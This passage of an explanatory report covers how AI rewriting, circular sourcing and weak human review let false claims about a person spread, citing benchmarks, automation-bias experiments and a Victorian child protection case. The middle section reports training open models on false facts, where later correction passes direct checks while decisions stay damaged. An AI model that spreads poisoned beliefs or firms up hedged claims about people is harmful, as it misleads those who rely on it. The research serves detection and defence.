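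The researchers then added three instructions to the prompt in turn, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty corrected the bias, bringing increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. But an individual applicant's file can still be distorted even if the changes balance out across many files. The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that changes how firmly the claim is stated.

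It is not clear why models favour firmer wording. The researchers tested whether models strengthen the claims they themselves rate as true, and found almost no correlation. Models may have learned the habits of particular kinds of writing, or the feedback companies use in training may reward decisive answers.

Even when a hedge is kept, it can make a model less likely to call a false claim false. Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, took false statements about the climate that three older models had correctly called false, and reworded them as uncertain. The models no longer called them false in about 25 per cent of cases, and in about half of cases with wording such as "it is believed that". This is not necessarily a mistake, because it can be true that people believe something false. But a hedge could help a false claim about a person pass an automatic check,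 and a later rewrite could then remove the hedge. No experiment has yet tested the two steps together.

### Why three copies are not three sources

The hiring manager saw the investigation mentioned in three places. Those mentions are stronger evidence if they are independent, and a short calculation with invented numbers shows how much stronger.

Suppose that before anyone opens the file, the odds that Whitlock faced an investigation are 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. Suppose also that a source is four times as likely to report an investigation if one took place as if none did. This figure of 4 is the source's *likelihood ratio*, and each independent source multiplies the odds by it:

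odds after reading = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent source

Three independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, turn odds of 1 to 9 into 64 to 9, a probability of about 88 per cent. If the memo and the briefing copy the recruiter's note, they would repeat the sentence whether or not it was true. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 9, as they were after the note alone, a probability of about 31 per cent.

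| What the manager has | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One source | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Three copies of one source | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One source, and a colleague who removes half of all false claims | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent sources | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Among 100 applicants whose files contain three copied mentions of an investigation, about 69 would have faced no investigation. A manager who treated the mentions as independent would expect that number to be only 12.

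A copy adds evidence for a claim if the person who made it would have removed the claim had it been false. A colleague who catches half of all false claims and keeps all the true ones doubles the odds that the claim is true, from 4:9 to 8:9. If the first source is a model that would have written the same sentence about any payroll manager, its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does an unchecked copy, so the probability stays at 10 per cent however many unchecked copies there are.

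### Whether models notice a shared origin

*LaunderBench*, the test in which Jiao and colleagues gave models web pages that all relied on one weak source, measures whether models make the manager's mistake. It contains 100 invented claims, each with five pages that show which other pages they cite. In one case, four pages give the melting point of an alloy called Karneth bronze as 924°C, and one of them calls the figure "well established". All four cite the fifth page, by a hobbyist who melts scrap in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading and is going by "gut".

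A model that distrusted everything would do well on these cases, so 96 of them have a matched control in which at least two independent primary records, such as a laboratory report and an official registry entry, support the same claim. A good model should accept the controls and reject the weak cases. Accepting a claim means presenting it as established. A second model judged whether each answer did this, and five human volunteers who checked a sample of 112 answers agreed with its judgement on every one.

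The twelve models accepted between 0 and 96 per cent of the weak cases. Seven accepted at least 29 per cent, and the other five accepted no more than 5 per cent. Those five also accepted 79 to 100 per cent of the controls, so they were not simply declining every case. When the six models with the highest rates accepted a weak claim, they cited agreement between several sources in 79 per cent of their answers.

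A model could still score low either because it followed the citations back to a single origin or because it noticed that one of the pages admits to guessing. To separate these explanations, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 new pairs of cases in which every page had the same neutral style. The two cases in each pair differed only in two citation links, so that the pages in one case traced back to a single origin and those in the other to two independent origins. The table gives percentages for eight of the twelve models.

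| Model | Weak cases accepted | Controls accepted | Neutral pages, one origin: accepted | Neutral pages, two origins: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |
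| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3, Opus and a separately tested preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers decisively when the links changed. The Gemini preview accepted 18 per cent with one origin and 99 per cent with two. Haiku and Sonnet accepted most of the neutral pages even when everything rested on one origin, although they had looked almost perfect on the weak cases. When the researchers rewrote the original pages to describe the claim as a personal guess, no model accepted more than 4 per cent.

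The neutral pages resemble a personnel file more closely. Recruiters do not mark guesses as guesses in their notes, so "left after payroll investigation" looks like any other entry. A model that relies on the tone of the original page would find no sign of doubt there. The original page may also be missing. In a small pilot with 30 cases, GPT-4o mini accepted 23 claims and Haiku accepted five when they saw only the confident copies. Neither model accepted any when every page carried the caveat.

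Invented claims keep a model from answering from memory, but they don't show whether the problem occurs with real ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore collected 20 documented cases of circular reporting, some of them about real people. For ten of these, including a claim about Mike Pompeo's service in the Gulf War, archives show an unsourced Wikipedia edit that predates every page repeating the claim. In six of the ten, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated the claim.

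When shown only the pages that repeated the claims in those ten cases, GPT-4o mini accepted seven claims and Opus accepted one. When the original unsourced edit was added, GPT-4o mini still accepted seven, as though the edit were another source in agreement, and Opus accepted none. But Opus had sometimes recalled a published correction from its training, and no such correction exists for a private person like Whitlock. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is on the web.

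### The judgement that never reached the next model

GPT-4o nearly always recognised a weak origin when asked directly, but most answers written from its own prose summary still presented the claim as established. The summary was only part of the problem, because GPT-4o also accepted 72 of the 100 claims when it could read the pages themselves. It seems to have used its ability to judge a source mainly when the task called for a judgement.

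Jiao and colleagues then attached the model's own label to the summary. This short structured entry recorded whether the claim rested on independent primary sources, a single unverified origin or circular reporting. The answering model received the summary and the label but not the pages. The researchers tested four older OpenAI models this way, on 100 weak cases each.

| Model | Weak cases it labelled correctly | Accepted from summary alone | Accepted with its own label | Accepted with Opus's label |
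|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

When GPT-4o used its own labels, the number of weak claims it accepted fell from 76 to 3, and those were the only three it had mislabelled. GPT-4o mini mislabelled most cases, and its own labels helped it much less. With labels from Claude Opus 4.8, which were all correct, the four models accepted none of the 400 weak claims. They accepted all 384 controls when those were labelled correctly. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, also labelled every weak claim correctly, and with its labels the four models again accepted none.

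The answering models followed wrong labels almost as consistently as correct ones. In one run, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the labels and described 41 of the 100 weak cases as resting on independent sources. The four answering models gave 164 answers to cases with a wrong label, and 159 of those answers presented the claim as established. None of the 236 answers to cases with a correct label did. If the hospital's software had marked the sentence about Whitlock as "verified", the briefing would very likely have repeated it as fact, and with more authority than before.

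Prose can also convey a warning, but less reliably when a model chooses the wording. When the researchers told Opus to explain in its summary how well the sources supported the claim, the answering models again accepted none of the 400 weak claims. But they also declined to present 40 of the 384 sound claims as established, because Opus had added other qualifications to the summaries. Turning the label into a fixed English sentence worked as well as the structured entry. The format therefore mattered less than making sure that no model rewrote the judgement before it was passed on. Labels in working systems need the same protection.

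The perfect scores come from an easy version of the task. Each handoff carried one claim, whereas a profile of Whitlock has five, and a label would have to stay attached to the right sentence. The pages also showed which other pages they cited. In a personnel file, nobody records that the memo was based on the note, so software would have to infer the link from dates and similar wording. The researchers collected the models' answers in June and July 2026, so flagship models released since may be better at judging sources without a label.

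### Correcting a fact without repairing the decision

A false claim can also enter a model through its training text, where there is no file entry to label or delete. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained open models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and tested them in two ways. The first test directly measured which capital the model favoured. The second was a game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted the answers.

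Eight models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100 per cent of cases in the direct test, but their answers in the game led to it in only 3 to 21 per cent. The models' answers to direct questions about a fact therefore did not predict what happened when a decision depended on it.

Tian and Rizoiu then trained one model further on the true facts. It preferred the right capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons, so it would have passed an ordinary check. But in the game, the right card was chosen only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random from eight cards. A copy of the model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 per cent after the same extra training.

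Only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital, and the model's yes-or-no answers had become close to random. The false training and the correction together therefore seem to have damaged the model's ability to use the fact at all, rather than leaving the old falsehood intact behind the correct answer. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. In that case, accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. This milder result may be more realistic, because the web usually contains both versions of a disputed claim. Each version of the experiment had only three runs.

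This result matters when a false story about someone has spread online. A developer who retrains a model on the correction, and checks only that it answers a direct question correctly, could miss errors in the summaries and decisions that depend on the fact. The result does not predict what would happen if the hospital corrected Whitlock's file, because a model starts afresh each time it reads a file.

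The second part of the study used a real story from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number as 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

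Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages gave the correct number, 24, but described the people as arrested for arson, 58 per cent of the answers repeated the claim about arrests. When the passages gave the wrong number but kept the wording about charges, none did. The harm came from how the posts described what had happened to these people, and correcting the number did not change that description. A note about Whitlock could be wrong in the same way if it gave the right employer and date but replaced the letter's "audit" with "investigation".

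## Experiments on people who review AI output

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that rules on automated decisions rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Three people could have caught the false sentence about Whitlock, some more easily than others. The recruiter had the employer's letter open, the colleague had only the recruiter's note, and the hiring manager had only the file.

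Accepting the false sentence was an error of commission, but a reviewer can also make an error of omission. If the letter had also said that the audit cleared Whitlock, and the profile had left this out, the profile might have contained no false statement for a reviewer to catch.

Psychologists studied both errors long before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two of the main reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew on research in aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed overreliance on machines to how people divide their limited attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed software that advises clinicians and found that excessive reliance may lead them to adopt incorrect advice. Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with or without a computed risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic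 AI*, the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. The machines in these studies mostly produced an alarm, a number or a category, whereas a chatbot's profile gives the reviewer several sentences to check, most of them true.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot of known quality

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance, such as which income a client must report. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct, from 53 per cent for some caseworkers to 100 per cent for others.

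Caseworkers scored 49 per cent on their own, 57 per cent with the worst chatbots and 76 per cent with the best, so even the worst chatbots helped on average. The harm appears only when the answers are broken down by question. On 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, and the table compares their answers with the other caseworkers' answers.

| Questions | Correct answers, no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
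|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

The last column follows from the other three. If caseworkers score *N* with no suggestion, *C* with a correct one and *W* with a wrong one, the chatbot's help and harm cancel out when the share of its suggestions that are right is:

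break-even accuracy = (*N* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

A chatbot that is usually wrong can still help on hard questions, because the caseworkers had little accuracy to lose. On easy questions it must be right about four times in five to help, though this figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Comparing a profile with a one-page letter is easy in the same sense, since a recruiter who had read only the letter would have been very unlikely to invent an investigation.

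The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

Reviewers who reject output at a fixed rate, whatever its quality, don't make it more reliable. In the earlier screening example, a model produced 90 true flags and 50 false ones, so 36 per cent were false. If reviewers reject 30 per cent of each, the employer loses 27 true flags. Of the 98 flags that remain, 35 are false, which is still 36 per cent.

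The experiment tested rules rather than facts about a person. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so reviewers who can open the source might do better. Thirty-seven per cent of the participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the analysis because real caseworkers are distracted too, and the results were similar without them.

### Physicians who had trained for it

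*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

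The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score averages all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted the model, so the loss was probably greater among those who read the wrong advice.

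The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), helps answer that question. Systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when clinicians saw a visual explanation of how the AI had reached its answer.

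The recruiter's work was more like correcting a draft than diagnosing a case. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply, and four of the replies contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately. If each reviewer lets 70 per cent of errors through, two working independently would let through about half. Three would let through about a third, but Whitlock's three readers were not independent in this way.

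Journalists are trained to question what they read, but they also missed errors in a very small study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025). Professionals edited AI-written scripts for short news videos. The AI had introduced four of the six major errors in the edited scripts and five of the eight minor ones. Many were errors of style, such as empty dialogue, rather than fact. One script included the phrase "training railings", which meant nothing to the editor. When asked about it, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

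### Screening equally qualified applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much recommendations about people change a reviewer's choices. They recruited adults in the United States online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified; two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included this candidate. Each remaining decision therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

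Without recommendations, participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-White candidates. The researchers also simulated an AI with a milder bias, copied from real models. For high-status jobs, this AI favoured White candidates 74 per cent of the time, and participants who saw its recommendations favoured them 75 per cent of the time.

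Distrusting the AI's recommendations did little to reduce their influence. Even participants who rated them as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations and is often part of bias training. They tended to choose candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype about 13 per cent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

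The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. No single recommendation was wrong, and the bias showed only across many decisions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a recommendation can settle a close choice, but it tells us little about whether recruiters overlook false statements. Most of the participants were also not professional recruiters. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites a finding that experienced recruiters who were openly sceptical of AI could still default to accepting its inconsistent recommendations. Comparable experiments on loan officers and insurance underwriters who check generated summaries are hard to find.

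### Noticing what is missing

Omissions are common in AI-written notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of software that drafts clinical notes from a consultation, in which missing information made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors. The paper also collects published figures on how often people notice omissions. Physicians reviewing drafts with planted errors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of omissions. Twelve radiologists caught 61.8 per cent on average, but these omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone.

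The three studies used different tasks, so the differences between them prove little. But they fit the explanation that people notice a gap when the text around it looks wrong or when they have the source in front of them. The hiring manager didn't have the source, and "Left after payroll investigation" reads as a complete sentence, so nothing in the text looked wrong.

Language models used as reviewers are much worse at detecting omissions than false additions. Fox and colleagues gave models a transcript and two versions of a clinical note, one sound and one with a single planted error, and had them score each version separately. Across eight ways of asking, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when something was missing (chance would give 50 per cent).

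Changing the wording of the question didn't solve this, apparently because "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look for. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then searched the note for each one. The more sensitive version flagged 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones. A recruiter could do the same by listing what the letter contains before reading the profile. Fox and colleagues did not test the method on people, so whether it helps them is unknown.

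### Judging first, and under time pressure

Reviewers may resist a wrong AI output better if they form their own view before seeing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the key threshold of 25% to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

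The researchers found automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The harm to the caseworkers, who saw the suggestion together with the question, was far greater: they lost about 45 correct answers in every 100 on easy questions. But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, and only a wrong suggestion could do this damage. The pathologists were also specialists doing familiar work. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that it helps to judge before seeing the AI's suggestion.

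*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders more directly. The trial had 70 clinicians, and the AI gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better in both arrangements than with conventional resources. So reading the AI's opinion first is not always harmful, at least when its advice is good. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that first-year medical students at Yale who wrote clinical notes and then revised them using AI drafts generally kept up the notes' quality.

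In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure gave up right answers no more often than the others, but their final estimates were less accurate. The résumé experiment didn't test the effect of time pressure, because everyone in it had the same four minutes.

### The cost of opening the source

An office may not have time to check every sentence. Suppose that tracing one sentence to its source takes two minutes, and that 200 applicants have profiles of five sentences each. Checking all 1,000 sentences would take about 33 hours. In an eight-hour day, a recruiter could check 240, enough for one per applicant. If the recruiter always checks the most damaging sentence about each applicant, Whitlock's will be among them. If the recruiter picks sentences at random, Whitlock's has about a one in four chance of being checked.

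People skip even quick checks. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. An author, a reviewer or an editor could have looked up any of these references. Not all of them came from AI, and the figures don't show how many false references reviewers caught.

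### Fluent wording and expertise

Readers seem to take length, and sometimes polish, as signs of quality. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. But according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), an earlier study found that peer reviewers judged papers written with AI help to be more polished but less substantive. Attribution to the AI was enough for the journalist to accept "training railings", even though the phrase was clumsy.

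Knowledge of the subject protects people less than one would hope. Caseworkers with more years of experience scored only slightly higher, and the physicians' 20 hours of training did not prevent a large loss. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the questions that people could answer well on their own. Expertise seems to help when experts have a reason to use it, which would fit the older finding that pilots who felt accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

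### Warnings and labels

A warning could give reviewers such a reason. Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers about a chatbot's limitations, but add that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work. Labelling a text as AI-written has a different weakness, because readers then discount everything in it. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that such labels made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. If a label made a manager trust all five sentences in Whitlock's profile a little less, it would not help the manager find the wrong one.

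Putting warnings on some claims can also raise trust in the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the "implied truth effect" in a paper on fake news headlines. Readers found false headlines without a warning more believable when some other false headlines carried one than when no headlines did. If a hospital marked only some statements in its files as unverified, the hiring manager might assume every unmarked statement had been checked.

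A label disclosing AI use can reassure readers as well as warn them. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study of news readers, used a short label stating that an AI tool had largely generated the article. A longer version added that human editors had reviewed the article before publication. Because reviewers miss many errors, such a statement can overstate what the review achieved.

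### Explanations and expressed uncertainty

Explanations are meant to let readers judge whether an output is sound. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested this with participants who used an AI model's predictions to judge people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Some participants also saw a language model's analysis, which made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they agreed with the AI when it was wrong. The result is relevant here because the participants were judging people. Together with Jabbour and colleagues' finding, it suggests that adding an explanation to a wrong output rarely keeps reviewers from being misled.

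Admitting uncertainty works somewhat better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers of their own. This seemed to be because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

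A hedge helps only if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The hedge also has to reach the reader. In the rewriting experiments, models often changed "appears" to "is", so a hedge that protected the recruiter might be gone before the manager read the file.

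### Repeated and retracted claims

The hiring manager came across the claim about Whitlock three times. Repetition may make a claim more believable even to someone who knows that copies add no evidence. Psychologists call this tendency to believe familiar statements the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how likely plausible general-knowledge statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of repeated statements rose each session, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of new statements did not rise.

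The effect also occurs with claims about people, at least famous ones. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) used false news headlines, many of them about politicians. People rated a headline as more accurate if they had seen it once before, even when it carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed it. The effect is plausible for a private person like Whitlock, since a reader has no other knowledge to set against the claim, but a study of headlines about politicians can't confirm it.

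Deleting the sentence after the manager has read it may not remove its influence. A claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after it is retracted, even when they understand and remember the retraction. This is called the *continued influence effect*. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a cupboard, and a later one stated that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the materials to explain the fire.

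Evidence is mixed on whether a retracted claim about a person still affects how others judge them. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) told participants something damaging about an invented political candidate and corrected it at once. Participants accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never heard the claim. In *Do False Allegations Persist?*, Ecker and Rodricks (2020) found that a retracted allegation no longer affected participants' reported impressions of a person. They measured only these reported impressions, so a smaller or less conscious effect could remain. The two results leave it uncertain whether a manager told that the investigation never happened would treat Whitlock like any other applicant.

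### When people ignore good advice

Reviewers also reject correct output. Caseworkers whose chatbot answered every question correctly still got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. Their accuracy levelled off once the chatbot's accuracy reached around 80 per cent, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". These caseworkers needed to follow more of the advice and the physicians in Pakistan less, but both groups had difficulty telling good advice from bad.

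People also lose interest in AI tools outside the laboratory. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, found that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reported that in hospitals that tried AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all those they sent. Experiments that give every participant a draft may therefore overstate how much AI text reaches patients. However, a clinician can edit a draft without checking it, for example by rewriting the greeting but leaving a wrong dose.

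People can also trust a text less when they suspect AI was involved. In the peer-review study that *LLM or Human?* cites, reviewers gave papers less credibility when they suspected AI authorship, but often guessed wrongly about which papers had used AI. Such distrust can't protect Whitlock, because the note in her file carries a recruiter's login and looks like a colleague's work.

### When people and machines do better together

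Physicians with AI help often do better than physicians alone but no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care than those without it, and took longer. Neither these physicians nor the clinicians in a trial by Everett and colleagues clearly outperformed the AI alone.

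Harm from wrong output can also be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. In only 12 of them, or 0.2 per cent, did adopting a wrong AI answer make a pathologist less accurate. The main reason is that the AI was wrong in just 120 assessments. The harm rate among those was 10 per cent, which is low but not negligible. The 0.2 per cent figure can't be used to judge how well reviewers resist AI errors, because it mostly counts assessments in which the AI made none.

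The best evidence that a person and a machine together can outperform either alone comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in the United States. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone, but this comparison rests on modelling because the trial had no group in which the score alone decided cases.

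The social workers did not simply follow the score. They knew the caller's current concern, which the score did not use, and their notes suggest that the score led them to look more closely at how a family's circumstances had changed. They also discussed each case as a group. The tool gave them only a number based on existing records, so it could not invent an event in a family's past. How social workers check AI-written notes is a separate question.

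*Better Together* (2025) found a similar result in two hiring experiments. Finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI-conducted interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The reports helped because they contained information that the résumés lacked, particularly for early-career technical jobs.

In both studies, one side supplied information that the other did not have. A manager who reads only the file adds nothing to what the model wrote and can only accept or reject it. Calling Whitlock's last employer would give the manager something to add.

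## Investigated cases in public files, journalism and web search

Six cases from 2023 to early 2026 arose in ordinary work at a child protection office, an immigration department, social work teams, a police force, a news website and a concert venue. In each, someone eventually noticed a false statement that a model had written or was alleged to have written.

The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. A privacy regulator investigated the child protection case, a police inspectorate examined the football case, and the news website admitted its error. The social work case comes from research interviews. Most public information about the immigration refusal and the cancelled concert comes from the people affected, their lawyers and reporters, so it calls for more caution.

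### A child protection report in Victoria

In 2023, child protection staff in the Australian state of Victoria took on the case of a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders. A child protection worker then drafted a Protection Application Report, which helps the court decide whether a child needs protection and what kind. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024, describes what happened next.

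The report included the department's information that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the doll among the family's strengths, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The report thus distorted a real detail, presenting a sign of danger as good parenting.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to turn bullet points into full paragraphs, but claimed to have removed names beforehand and checked the text afterwards. The commissioner's office concluded that the worker had probably entered the names into ChatGPT, because the suspect passages were full of them, and removing and restoring them would have used up the time that ChatGPT was supposed to save.

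The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed unusual language and a weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one, told the people affected and notified the commissioner. The error did not change any decision about the child.

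The manager could have caught the contradiction from the report alone, because it contained both descriptions of the doll. The lawyer became suspicious partly because the report had American spellings, overly positive descriptions of the parents and sentences that made no sense. The same error in plain departmental prose might have gone unnoticed for longer. The parents were also unlikely to object to an error that favoured them, and the child was too young to challenge a court report.

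Investigators never saw what the worker typed or what ChatGPT replied. The department could not view the worker's ChatGPT history, and its own logs recorded only which staff had visited the site. The commissioner's office inferred that the model had received information about the case and got the context wrong, but the model may have received only a note that the child had toys. The finding that the worker used ChatGPT to help write the report is much better supported, because the worker admitted it.

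The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled within a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. The reviewers sometimes disagreed, because a poor passage could also come from problems with the unit's ordinary practice. One of the examples described unwashed dishes, empty pizza boxes and mildew on the bathroom walls of a family's home. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a worker saw all of this or a model expanded a short note into a description of a typical messy house.

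The figure of 100 is therefore not a count of false records. The department judged that none of these documents could have affected the risk assessment as badly as the original report did, and the commissioner's office agreed after reading nine examples.

The office found serious breaches of two privacy principles, one on the accuracy of personal information and one on its security. The department had no rules on when staff could use tools like ChatGPT, and there was no evidence that it had trained ordinary staff on the risks. The worker's team had known about the ChatGPT use for at least three months. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT site in the second half of 2023. When the department asked them for examples of how they used such tools, ten replied.

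The commissioner's office ordered the department to ban its child protection staff from using chatbots and to block the main ones until November 2026. The department accepted both breaches but said the investigation had not found staff using generative AI to write content for sensitive work. The office replied that it had found staff doing this.

### A residence application in Canada

Kémy Adé has a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing and was a postdoctoral research fellow at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. In late February 2026 the immigration department refused her application, citing a mismatch between her duties and the Canadian experience she had claimed. The Toronto Star first reported the case a month later.

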